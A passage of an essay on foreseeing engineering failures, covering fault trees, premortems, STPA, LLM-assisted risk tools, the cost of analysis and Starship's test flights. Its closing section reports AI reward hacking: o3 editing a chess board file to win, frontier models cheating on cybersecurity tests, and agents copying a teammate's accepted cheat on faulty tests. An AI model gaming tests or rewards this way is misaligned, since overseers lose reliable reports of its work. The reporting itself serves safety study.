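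Artemis I and the Aloha accident are closer to the pessimists' view. In the Aloha case, engineers had good reasons for a false belief about cracks. In both cases, testing, the usual safeguard, had made engineers more confident in the wrong answer. Consulting more people would not necessarily have helped, because they would probably have trusted the same tests.

These cases show that a failure can surprise an organisation even when the knowledge needed to foresee it already exists, so surprise alone is poor evidence for the pessimists. They do not show that a team could have picked out the right warning at the time. To find that out, researchers would have to follow up the failures that teams rule out and count how many later happen. At Oroville, two of the 31 failures that had been ruled out happened in just over two years, but investigators only looked at that list because the spillways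 had failed.

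## Whether better procedures help teams foresee more

The reviewers at Oroville judged the dam largely from the information in earlier reviews. People tend to treat any list of possible failures this way, giving too little weight to what is missing from it. A procedure for finding more failures has to overcome this tendency, and psychologists have measured how strong it is.

### Judging what a list leaves out

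In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they published in 1978 that used a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine and mischief, plus a seventh for "all other problems".

One group of students saw the whole tree. Two other groups saw trees with three branches removed. The students had to imagine 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start, and divide them among the branches they could see. The researchers warned them that the named branches probably didn't cover everything.

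Failures from a missing branch belong under "all other problems". Students with the full tree put about 8 of the 100 failures there, and another 39 under starting, ignition and mischief. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put about 47 under "all other problems", but they put 14. The researchers later repeated the experiment with professional car mechanics.

| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the pruned tree | Consistent answer |
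|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8 | 14.0 | 46.8 |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8 | 22.7 | 61.1 |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0 | 21.5 | 44.1 |

The last column comes from the answers of people who saw the full tree, so it tests whether the two groups agree but doesn't measure how often cars really break down.

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to omissions as the students, but they did better than that suggests. Their answer was about half the consistent one, while the two student groups' answers were 30% and 37% of it. Only 29 mechanics took part, including the 13 who saw the full tree, so the difference could be chance. Still, expertise seems to reduce the bias without eliminating it. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*,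 people who knew more about the subject were also less biased, but they too failed to adjust completely.

In a second experiment, people who saw a pruned tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. An engineering team could make the same mistake and conclude that its system is safe because its list of possible failures is short.

The layout of a list also affects people's judgments. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein report in *Fault Trees* (2012, a reprint of the 1978 paper) that people judged a branch more important when it was shown as two separate branches. An FMEA team that splits "pump fails" into "pump doesn't start" and "pump stops running" may therefore give pump failure more weight without having learned anything new about it.

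Slovic and colleagues attribute the result to availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In another of their studies, people thought accidents killed about as many Americans as diseases did, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. Accidents get more newspaper coverage and are easier to remember. When a branch is missing, people aren't prompted to think of examples of its failures, so those failures seem rare.

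Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, consider credibility as another possible explanation. A person may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. That would be a reasonable assumption for someone taking part in an experiment, but it is dangerous for a safety team, because the tree may have come from a colleague who was relying on the team to find the gaps.

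The British lung radiotherapy team was in a similar position. It worked from its facilitator's draft and added only four entries. The members may have had little to add, or the draft may have looked complete because it was long. A facilitator could avoid the problem by asking members to write their own lists before seeing a draft.

### Premortems and the 30% claim

In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed and explains why. The leader describes the plan and then announces that it has been a disaster. The members write down reasons on their own, then take turns giving one reason at a time until nobody has any left. Finally, they look for ways to strengthen the plan.

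EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), written by contractors who run sites for the US Department of Energy, forbids talking during the writing stage because the most vocal members otherwise tend to decide what everybody else thinks about. It also recommends inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project.

Advocates of premortems often say the method improves foresight by 30%. The psychologist Gary Klein gave this figure in his 2007 Harvard Business Review article, *Performing a Project Premortem*. He wrote that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", and credited the finding to a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington.

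Collins, in *The premortem*, went back to the study and found that people gave about 30% more reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly happened than when they imagined that it might. Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess the quality of those reasons. Klein added the word "correctly" when he described their result.

Counting the reasons a team lists doesn't measure how useful they are. Suppose a team would normally list ten ways for a project to fail, and a premortem raises this to 13. If the project later fails for one of the three new reasons, the premortem improved the list by far more than 30%, but if all three are fanciful, it didn't improve the list at all.

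### What later trials measured

Collins calls the academic literature on premortems thin. Most of the trials since 1989 have not measured whether teams foresaw the failures that occurred.

In 2010, Veinott and colleagues measured how confident 178 university students were in a plan for a lockdown during an outbreak of H1N1 flu. Each student assessed the plan using one of five methods. A premortem, in which students imagined that the plan had failed, lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. After the students had thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. That is a fair assumption for most plans, because experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow, but a premortem would presumably lower confidence in a good plan too.

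Gallop and Bischoff came closer to measuring foresight in 2016. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either premortems or brainstorming. The teams then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. A panel of senior academics scored each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method had produced it. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored above 70 on both measures.

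The torpedo plan came from a real project that had run into problems its planners did not expect, and the panel checked which teams had named those problems. The premortem teams did better on this test too. This is the best evidence that premortems help people list failures that go on to happen, but it comes from one project and 101 people, who make only about 20 teams, or ten for each method. In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, a thesis on the same comparison, Gallop reports that the premortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests.

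*Improving Planning*, a 2017 thesis, reports another trial, which measured how teams performed after planning. In it, 52 US Army cadets worked in teams on six field exercises with little time to plan. Half of the planning used a premortem and half used a standard military method. Teams committed fewer fouls when they had used the premortem. They may have foreseen more of the problems, or they may have been more careful because they had just thought about failure. An engineer who wants a more complete list of possible problems needs to know which explanation is right.

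Premortems can also push people towards the wrong causes. Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, found that premortems reduced overconfidence but led people to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, instead of their own skill or effort. A design team with this bias might list a late supplier and an unusual storm but leave out a mistake in its own calculations. The leader could correct for this by asking for a second list covering only failures the team had caused.

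Even a good list of possible problems doesn't guarantee a better plan. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams that each ran a premortem early in a year-long project. The teams gave an average of 17.8 reasons why their game might fail, and a main one was that the design was too complicated. Surprisingly few teams then simplified their design. The study had no comparison group, so we don't know whether teams without a premortem would have simplified even less.

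### How much a premortem leaves for other methods

The largest set of records comes from the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear site where engineers treat liquid radioactive waste. EFCOG reviewed 39 premortems held there. Each took about three hours and produced a list of 11 to 60 risks, for a total of 1,232.

On some projects, the team later did a second review, using guide lists to look for risks in each activity, such as design or construction. Of the 425 risks that ended up on these projects' registers, 313 (74%) came from the premortem and 112 from the later review. The contractors concluded that premortems identify "the vast majority of risks".

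That split would look much the same if the two methods were equally good. Suppose each would find 65% of all the risks, independently of the other. The method used first would be credited with its full 65%, and the second with only 65% of the remaining 35%, or about 23%. The first method would then account for 74% of the risks on the register purely because it was used first, and about 12% of all the risks would be missed by both.

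The contractors also didn't compare the register with what later went wrong. Their organisation had used premortems for almost eight years and was deciding whether to recommend them, so they weren't neutral judges. But their figures show that a team can hold a productive premortem and still have many risks left to find. The risks found later were about as serious as the ones already listed. The contractors suggest that the teams found them because the guide lists made the search more focused and because the teams knew more about their projects by then.

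A guide list counters availability by reminding people of categories they have forgotten. Slovic and colleagues offer one for technical experts, drawn from past mistakes. They say experts tend to overlook human error, slow cumulative effects, how a system behaves as a whole, and common causes of failure. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, for instance, the cables controlling the safety systems ran so close together that a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems.

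Experts also forget that people respond to safety measures. Dams and levees make floods rarer but encourage people to build on the flood plain. Each flood then does so much more damage that the average yearly loss can rise. No component has to fail for this to happen, so engineers working only from a parts list would be unlikely to think of it.

Slovic and colleagues warn that discussing an unlikely danger makes it easier to picture, and so makes it seem more probable, regardless of the evidence. Although spending an afternoon describing a catastrophe in detail helps a team list it as a possible failure, the team is then poorly placed to estimate its probability. It would be sensible to make the estimates on another day, or to have people who weren't there make them.

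### How STPA works

An FMEA team starts from the parts. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the analyst starts from the accident and asks which commands could bring it about, even if nothing has broken. Koivisto applied the method to the backup cooling for the spent fuel pool at the Loviisa plant, in four steps:

1. **Define the loss and the hazards.** The loss was melting fuel. It could happen if the water boiled down to the top of the fuel, or if something blocked the channels that cool it.
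2. **Draw the control structure.** This diagram shows who or what gives each command, and what information comes back. At Loviisa, the control room asks a field operator to connect a water source, the field operator opens valves by hand, and gauges report the water level.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analyst asks whether it would be dangerous to leave it out, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. One answer was that the field operator might connect the wrong water source.
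4. **Explain how each could happen.** The operator might connect the pump to an emergency tank that was already empty because the instructions were wrong. The analyst also looks for correct commands that have no effect. For example, there might be air in the pipe and, during a severe accident, nobody could reach the valve that releases it, so the pump would break.

In the empty tank example, the pump and valves work and the operator follows the instructions. A team that looked only for broken parts could easily miss this failure.

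### Comparisons with older methods

Koivisto compared the results with the plant's existing fault tree. STPA found all 40 of the equipment failure modes that an FMEA had found, and scenarios similar to the four known operator errors. It explained these errors more fully by giving separate reasons for them, whereas the existing model had a single probability for operators failing either to recognise that they needed the system or to operate it.

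Koivisto still thought the method offered little benefit for the added time. The analysis produced many scenarios even for this simple system, and STPA includes no way to rank them. The nuclear experts Koivisto consulted found the control diagram the most useful part, because it brought information from many documents into one picture that people from different disciplines could discuss.

This system gave STPA little chance to show its strengths, because it has no automatic control. People operate the valves by hand or the flow moves them, so the analysis could hardly reveal the software problems that the method's supporters care most about. Adding unsafe commands from digital controllers made Williams and Clark's list of cut sets much longer, which suggests that the gain depends on how much of a system software controls. Matching 40 known failure modes also tests only whether STPA misses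 what FMEA finds, and can't show whether STPA finds failures outside those 40.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees on the software that controls a train's doors, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warnings. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group analysed all three systems, using a different method for each. The students had two hours of training before each task and up to two hours to list safety requirements, which are what the software must do, or must never do, to prevent an accident.

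| Method | Average share of all requirements | Average share of all types of requirement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first of these measures recall, which normally means the share of the right answers that someone finds. They had no list of right answers, so they divided the number of requirements from each group by the total from all three. The averages add up to 100%. They would add up to more if different groups had found some of the same requirements and the researchers had counted each shared requirement only once in the total. The figures therefore show each method's share of the combined output, but not how many of the STPA requirements the other groups missed.

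The second measure avoids this problem, because several groups could find the same type of requirement. On this measure STPA's lead over FMEA was small. The researchers also drew part of their classification from a book by Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, and this may have favoured the method.

The STPA groups spent about 23% more time than the FMEA groups but wrote roughly 36% more requirements, so they were slightly faster per requirement. The study nonetheless concludes that STPA was less efficient, because it took longer. Neither result is secure, because there were only three reports for each method, all by students with little experience of safety analysis.

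Who ran each comparison may have affected its result. Leveson and her colleagues compared STPA with the standard aerospace process on an aircraft's wheel brakes and, according to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, found hazards that the standard process had missed, particularly ones involving software and people. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner worked in a research group where a student was developing software to support STPA. Koivisto, who works for an engineering consultancy, was the least impressed with STPA. These differences may reflect the systems they chose as much as their loyalties, but they are a reason to want tests by people with no stake in the answer.

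All three comparisons counted what analysts wrote down. A team that adopts STPA can reasonably expect a longer list, with more entries about software and operators, which were weak points in several of the accidents described earlier. To find out whether the team would also foresee more of the failures that happen, researchers would need to have separate teams analyse the same new system with different methods, then seal the lists and later compare them with a few years of operating records.

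### Language models as analysts

A language model can suggest hundreds of possible failures in a few minutes, without the social pressure that can stop people from contradicting a project manager. Sarchosoglou, Genitsarios and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy*, built one into a website for hospital staff. They collected 728 failure modes from ten earlier analyses and merged the duplicates, leaving 419. They then added a form for users to submit new ones and an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

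The researchers tested the assistant on seven questions, four about preventing failures and three about past incidents. All seven answers were partly correct, but all contained invented details. One question was how to stop staff from forgetting to report that a patient has a pacemaker. The assistant sensibly suggested standard forms, a checklist and an alert in the patient's record. But it attributed the advice to particular sections of the professional guidance on FMEA, and those references were wrong.

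For a team looking for ideas, a false reference matters less than a false failure rate, because the team can still judge a checklist on its merits. A made-up incident does more harm than a false reference, because people may treat it as evidence that a failure happens.

A question like the one about pacemakers starts from a failure that somebody has already thought of, so the test shows that the assistant could suggest remedies but not whether it could find failures that a team had missed. The 51 professionals who filled in a survey typically rated the toolkit four out of five, including for its potential to reduce errors, but these ratings were impressions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better.

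During the evaluation, users submitted 14 failure modes, several of which were missing from the database. One was scheduling a patient to receive radiotherapy both from a machine outside the body and from a source placed inside it on the same day. The database combined ten analyses but still lacked some fairly ordinary mistakes, which people noticed while working.

A proper test of a language model would resemble the hospital counts. Researchers would give the model and a human team the same description of a process, then compare both lists with incidents that neither had seen. The incidents would have to come from after the model's training, because the model might otherwise reproduce published reports. Researchers would also have to limit the length of the lists or count the false alarms. A list of 2,000 entries would match most incidents but be too long for any hospital to act on.

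Consulting several models may add less than it seems to. Ron and colleagues' coding agents often made the same mistakes even though they worked separately. Models trained on the same published analyses might also miss the same failures, much as neither antibiotic team included omitted doses in its analysis.

The car experiment suggests that, in the meantime, such a tool is better used after team members have written their own lists, so that the model can only add to them. A team that starts with a model's fluent, well-organised list may not notice what is missing, like the students with the pruned tree.

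### Feeding incident reports back into the list

The remaining remedy is to add failures to the list as they occur. The German radiotherapy department added 16 failure modes this way in 15 months. Reports of failures can also correct an existing entry, as they did for the British team's entry on outlining errors.

This works best for failures that happen often. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a simple way to estimate how much it leaves out, which he credited to Alan Turing. Suppose a hospital records 100 incidents in a year, and 20 of them are of a kind that occurred only once. Even if staff add every reported failure to the list, the chance that the next incident will be of a kind the hospital has never recorded is about 20 in 100. The estimate assumes that the hospital's equipment and procedures stay the same, so a new machine would make the chance higher.

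Foreseeing rare failures takes more experience than one organisation has. If a mistake happens once in 50 years at a typical hospital, most staff will never see it. A hundred hospitals that pooled their reports would see it about twice a year. But someone has to read the reports and recognise the one that matters, and the reporting system failed at this step before the Three Mile Island accident.

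Reports may also narrow what people imagine. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains had trouble picturing a flood larger than any they had seen, and that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they worried about. A safety team that builds its list from last year's incidents could likewise prepare well for repeats of them without becoming any better prepared for a worse failure.

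The German safety officers' worst-case scoring partly avoids this. A team can go further and ask what else would have had to go wrong for the incident to become a disaster. At Davis-Besse in 1977, the reactor would have had to be running at full power, and the operators would have had to take longer to find the open valve. This is close to what happened at Three Mile Island 18 months later.

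## How much effort prediction deserves

Premortems, guide lists and STPA can all add possible failures to a team's list, but they take time that engineers could spend on tests, monitoring or wider safety margins. The value of another hour of prediction is the chance that it exposes a failure, multiplied by the loss the team avoids by knowing early. The team should keep predicting as long as that value is higher than what the same hour would yield elsewhere.

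### A worked example

Suppose a company is developing a small aircraft with a hidden flaw. If the flaw reaches service, it will cause a crash that costs $10 million, including a value for the lives lost. An hour of analysis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the flaw, so the hour is worth $10,000.

An hour of test flying has a 1 in 100 chance of exposing the flaw by causing a crash. If the company flies the aircraft by remote control over empty land, that crash will cost only $1 million. The company still saves a net $9 million, so an hour of testing is worth $90,000, nine times as much as an hour of analysis.

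Now suppose the aircraft can't fly without people on board. A crash during a test would kill them and cost the same $10 million as a crash in service. Finding the flaw through a test crash saves nothing, so analysis is now the better choice, even though an hour of analysis is still only a tenth as likely to find the flaw as an hour of testing.

The company could also fit a parachute, which would help whatever the cause of the crash. If fitting one takes 500 hours and reduces the expected loss by $1 million, each hour is worth $2,000. Analysis is the better use of time at first, but analysts tend to find the obvious failures early, so their chance of finding another one falls. Once that chance drops below 1 in 5,000 per hour, the company should stop analysing and start on the parachute.

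Real teams don't know these chances, but they can estimate them roughly by recording when they added each entry and whether it changed the design. A team with a 1 in 100 chance per hour of finding something important would find nothing important in 20 hours about 82% of the time. A run of fruitless meetings is therefore a good reason to stop when the stakes are modest, but not when a failure could kill people.

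### What an analysis costs

At the British radiotherapy centre, staff spent 30 hours on an analysis that listed 36 failure modes, or about 50 minutes each. The facilitator, who drafted most of the list, worked 14 of those hours. Gilmore and Rowbottom compare this with a radiosurgery analysis by Schuller and colleagues, which took 258 hours and listed 409 failure modes, or about 38 minutes each. Ashley, Armitage and Neary (2010), in *A practical guide to Failure Mode and Effects Analysis in health care*, advise a hospital team to plan 10 to 15 hours of meetings for its first FMEA, even on a narrow topic. For a team of seven, that is 70 to 105 staff hours.

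These figures don't show how much an extra hour of analysis gains. The teams studied different treatments in different amounts of detail, and a team can double the length of its list by splitting every entry in two. The figures also count entries, not failures prevented. To measure the gain, researchers would have to save one team's list after 10, 20 and 40 hours, then compare each version with the incidents that followed.

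The two hospital teams that analysed antibiotics come closest to such a test. Each team's meetings took about 42 staff hours. Of the 11 failures that Shebl checked against incident counts, one team had listed nine and the other six, so a hospital with one team's list would have gained either two or five failures by adding the other's. On average, doubling the staff hours by using a second team increased the number of failures found by about half. A single team that met for twice as long might have gained less, because it would have had no new people to contribute ideas.

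Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber, who compared those teams, later reviewed the wider evidence in *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?* (2012). They conclude that FMEA is very time-consuming and that its scores are neither reliable nor valid. They advise against using it as a quantitative method for choosing or studying safety measures, but say that having people from different professions map the process together seems valuable.

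This suggests that a team short of time should cut the scoring first. Scoring revealed misunderstandings at the British centre, but a team could probably find these faster by asking each member to describe the failure in a sentence.

### Is early discovery much cheaper?

The case for analysis also depends on how much a team saves by finding a problem early. Software engineers often cite a chart from Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, in which a mistake in a program's requirements costs about 40 times as much to fix at acceptance testing as at the start.

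Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, examined the claim that delayed issues are harder to resolve and traced nearly every citation for it to Boehm's book or related work. Boehm had drawn on large projects from the 1970s, and the original data points are not available. A later NASA report cited nine studies for the claim, only one of which used real project data.

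Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged their work in minutes, so the researchers could divide the time spent on each review or test by the number of mistakes it removed. A typical requirements mistake took 13 minutes to find and fix in a requirements review, 33 minutes in integration testing and 24 minutes in system testing. A 40-fold increase from 13 minutes would have been almost nine hours.

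The only statistically significant increase was for planning mistakes, which took three times as long to remove in unit testing as in a requirements review. But repair times varied so much that the analysis could easily have missed a doubling. The study is strong evidence against a 40-fold increase in projects like these, but much weaker evidence that delay doesn't increase repair time at all.

Most of the projects were also small. Half lasted 61 days or less, and the typical team had six people. All used the same management method, and the data stopped before delivery. At industry workshops, engineers from Toshiba and IBM reported that on large projects, a mistake found after delivery cost 137 and 117 times as much to fix as one found early. Menzies and colleagues could not check those figures, but their data do not contradict them.

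They accept that early mistakes in a basic design that is hard to change may still be very expensive. They give the example of an aircraft carrier, whose designers have to settle the overall structure early, while programmers can keep revising the software for its lifts and radar displays.

The same reasoning applies to hardware that is already built. A programmer can correct a line of code in minutes, but an engineer who finds a weak metal part may have to scrap both the part and the tools that made it. Engineers could add a vent to the Tooele incinerator cheaply during construction, but nobody could replace the weak foundation under Oroville's spillway without tearing up the concrete. These examples show why delay is expensive, but they don't give a general multiplier like Boehm's.

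### Starship and Orion

SpaceX and NASA made opposite choices about how to develop a spacecraft. SpaceX wants its two-stage rocket, Starship, to be reusable and eventually carry people. It launched Starship 15 times without a crew between April 2023 and November 2026, and five launches failed. In the Artemis programme, NASA's Orion capsule flew only once without a crew before it carried astronauts.

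SpaceX used some flights to find out how much damage its upper stage could survive. On the sixth flight, engineers left heat-shield tiles off key areas, and the upper stage still reached the ocean with little damage to its flaps. Nobody would try that with astronauts aboard. NASA relied more on analysis and ground tests, but only a flight revealed the cracking in Orion's heat shield.

By late 2026 SpaceX's approach was producing results. Starship first reached orbit on 28 September. In November the launch tower's mechanical arms caught a returning ship for the first time, after a flight of about 22 and a half hours (Xinhua, *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower*, 2026). The booster, or lower stage, was still not reliable. In July its landing burn appeared to fail and it exploded when it hit the water (Cameron and Kovac, *SpaceX launches Starship on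 successful test flight*, 2026).

SpaceX keeps its hazard analyses private, so outsiders can't calculate its coverage. But the safeguards on each failed flight give some idea of what the company's engineers had foreseen.

| Flight | What failed | Safeguard already in place |
|---|---|---|
| 1, April 2023 | Engines shut down and the rocket spun out of control. The launch also badly damaged the pad | A self-destruct system, though the rocket stayed intact for 40 seconds after it activated |
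| 2, November 2023 | The booster lost engines after separation, and a fire cut off communications with the ship | A self-destruct system |
| 7, January 2025 | Propellant leaked and the ship's engines shut down | Systems for coping with leaks, which could not handle one this large |
| 8, March 2025 | An engine failed and caught fire, and the ship lost control | A self-destruct system |
| 9, May 2025 | Fuel leaked and the ship lost control | A procedure for making the ship safer before it broke up |

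SpaceX had prepared for a rocket that went out of control, which a lenient researcher could count as foreseeing all five failures. But that category is as broad as the vague entries that inflate coverage in hospitals, and it would not have helped an engineer prevent any of the failures. Flight 7 is the clearest case of a specific prediction, because the engineers had expected leaks, although they underestimated how large one could be. They added a water system to the launch pad before Flight 2, so they had either not expected the damage on Flight 1 or decided to risk it.

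The cost of each failure is also uncertain, because the published figures cover the whole programme. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Has Spent More Than $15 Billion on Starship Rocket* (2026) puts spending at about $3 billion in 2025, a year with five flights. That is about $600 million per flight, but it includes development work SpaceX would have needed even if every flight had succeeded.

Even a company that can afford to lose rockets may be doing too little analysis, because failures also cause expensive delays. Flight 7 was supposed to release ten dummy satellites, but no Starship released any until Flight 10, 222 days later. At the 2025 rate, SpaceX spent about $1.8 billion on Starship in that time. If the failures wasted a fifth of that, the delay cost about $360 million. Another 100,000 hours of analysis at $200 an hour would have cost $20 million, so it would have been worthwhile if it had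 more than about a 6% chance of preventing the delay.

These sums leave out other losses. The journalists Roulette and Wang report that SpaceX designed Starship's payload bay to fit its next generation of Starlink satellites, so a delay to the rocket can also delay the satellites. Failures can also affect others, such as airlines that must route flights around falling debris.

SpaceX's record is still poor evidence that Starship would be safe for a crew. SpaceX lost the first three ships of a new version, on Flights 7 to 9, which fits Downer's view that experience counts for less when a design changes. All six launches since then have succeeded, but a rocket that failed 39% of the time would have about a 5% chance of six straight successes. SpaceX would need about 1,500 launches without a failure to show by flying alone that the risk was below 1 in 500.

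Orion's flights provide even less statistical evidence, because the capsule has flown only twice since the Artemis programme began. NASA's confidence in it has to come mainly from analysis and ground tests. SpaceX will also have to rely more on analysis before Starship carries people, although it can keep flying without them for longer. NASA plans an uncrewed Starship landing on the Moon before astronauts land there in one.

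### Paperwork and shared understanding

Hours spent on analysis make a system safer only if someone acts on the results. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish "safety work", meaning activities intended to manage safety, from the prevention of injury itself. They argue that safety work is mainly a performance. Because organisations struggle to show that they have prevented injuries, they offer evidence of safety work instead. A completed FMEA, for instance, shows that a team met to analyse possible failures, but it does not prove that patients are safer.

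The Oroville Dam panel criticized the dam's owner for mistaking compliance for safety. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) describes a similar problem in the daily work of safety staff. The staff concentrated on administration, demonstrating that work had been done, and dealing with colleagues. They found it harder to get physical changes made, and often couldn't say what a task was meant to achieve.

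Published analyses that list many possible failures don't always suggest many remedies. In the review by Hindmarsh and colleagues, an American analysis led by Ford in 2020 has 594 failure modes and three remedies, while a German one led by Lohmann in 2022 has 38 hazards and 50 remedies. Several have no remedies, including Gilmore and Rowbottom's. These analyses may still have been useful, because Gilmore and Rowbottom set out to test a method of assessing risk, and hospitals may make changes that they never publish.

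A team that counts only its meetings will underestimate the work its analysis creates. Hindmarsh and colleagues found that the remedies tended to add to a department's workload. The British centre treats about 350 lung cancer patients a year, so a new five-minute check for each one would take 29 hours a year, about as long as the whole FMEA.

A company that couldn't convince regulators and customers that it was doing enough safety work would have to stop operating, so Rae and Provan don't conclude that organisations should abandon it. Analysis done to convince regulators and customers can be worth paying for, but the company shouldn't count the time spent on it as effort to find failures.

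Defenders of FMEA argue instead that people learn how the system works by analysing it together. *Failure mode and effects analysis*, a UK study of hospital staff's views, drew on interviews with 20 pharmacists and a nurse who led work on medicines. The interviewees considered the method subjective but structured, and thought it brought health professionals together. Dean Franklin and colleagues' support for process mapping fits the defenders' argument, as does the nuclear experts' preference for the control diagram over the rest of Koivisto's STPA.

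This benefit is plausible, and a count of failure modes would miss it. An oncologist who learns that nobody checks a particular form may start checking it without adding anything to the list. But the evidence is mostly people's impressions of their own meetings. A researcher could test the claim by asking team members separately, before and after the analysis, what happens at each step and who would notice a mistake, then comparing how accurate their answers were. The benefit would depend on who takes part, so a hospital that paid a consultant to write the whole analysis would lose most of it.

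### When to analyse and when to test

Analysis deserves the most effort when a failure would do irreversible harm and engineers can't safely provoke it, as with the collapse of a dam. It works best when engineers already understand the mechanisms involved, such as rusting bolts or pumps that share a power supply. They can then find a danger by checking drawings and records, which costs far less than rebuilding the system.

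Testing deserves more of the effort when a failure costs little money, affects only a small area and lets engineers try again. Testing is especially useful for new designs and for software with many interacting parts, because engineers may not know which failures to look for. A web company that can reverse a faulty update within minutes has little reason to spend weeks predicting its effects.

The hardest case is a new technology that could do irreversible harm in ways nobody understands. Analysts don't know enough to list the dangers, and a full test could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. Engineers can test small versions, add safety margins and expand slowly, but some risk will remain. If that risk is too high, the best option may be not to build the system, as Perrow advises.

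Even a team that relies on testing has to predict what a failed test could damage. On Starship's 15th flight, the booster's computer detected a guidance problem on the way back to the launch tower. The booster abandoned the catch and headed for a backup landing point offshore, where it exploded just above the water (Malik, 2026, *SpaceX says Starship Flight 15 booster aborted 'chopsticks' catch*). To protect the tower, SpaceX's engineers had to foresee that the booster might not be fit to return to it, but they didn't have to foresee that particular fault.

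## How specific a failure prediction should be and how to state its uncertainty

SpaceX protected its launch tower by acting on a fairly vague prediction, that a returning booster might be unfit to catch. A prediction of one particular guidance fault would have been more precise but much less likely to come true. Each added detail lowers the chance that a prediction is right, because the detail has to be right too. But details help engineers choose a remedy and judge the prediction afterwards.

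### Three levels of detail

A prediction can name only the kind of failure, add the mechanism, or also give the place and time. The table shows one prediction at each level for the cooling system with two backup pumps. The probabilities are based on the earlier estimate that a shared cause disables both pumps one time in 1,000, and on the assumptions that floods account for a quarter of those cases, that a fifth of floods enter through one cable duct, and that the plant is equally likely to need the pumps in any month.

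| Level | Prediction | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | When the plant next needs the pumps, a shared cause will stop both | 1 in 1,000 |
| Mechanism | The shared cause will be a flood in the pump room | 1 in 4,000 |
| Place and time | The flood will come through the north cable duct, in January | 1 in 240,000 |

An engineer who knows only the kind of failure can still act, for example by replacing one pump with a steam-driven pump in another building. This is expensive, but it protects against many shared causes that nobody has listed. An engineer who also knows that the mechanism is flooding could raise both pumps off the floor, which costs less but helps only against floods. Sealing the duct before January is cheaper still, but it wouldn't stop water from coming under the door.

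The engineer can stop adding detail to a failure prediction when more detail wouldn't change the remedy. For example, if raising the pumps is affordable, nobody needs to work out which opening the water will come through.

Vague predictions are hard to score, as the hospital counts showed. It is also hard to learn from a very precise prediction like the January one, which would almost certainly turn out wrong even if the engineers understood the pump room perfectly. A team should therefore score each level of detail separately, so that it gets credit for expecting a flood even if it picked the wrong month.

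### A prediction about AI from 2016

AI research offers a test of how well predictions hold up at each level. Developers train many AI systems by giving them a score, called a reward, for doing a task well. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned of "reward hacking", in which a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might turn off its camera. Amodei, Olah and colleagues, who wrote the paper, expected the problem to become more common as AI systems and their surroundings grew more complex.

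The kind of failure they predicted did occur. In a 2025 experiment, Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 model to beat a much stronger chess program. Ward (2026, *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*) reports that o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs, and describes it editing the file that stored the board. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The institute had not prompted any of them to cheat, and it treats the cheating rates it measured as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

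The 2016 predictions about mechanisms did less well. Amodei and colleagues listed six ways reward hacking could arise. In one, a system playing a board game might tamper with the sensor that counts the score, which is close to what o3 did. They also suggested isolating a system from whatever computes its reward, and a similar barrier around the board file would have stopped o3's hack.

Their list did not include cheating that spreads from one AI agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of agents that could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated.

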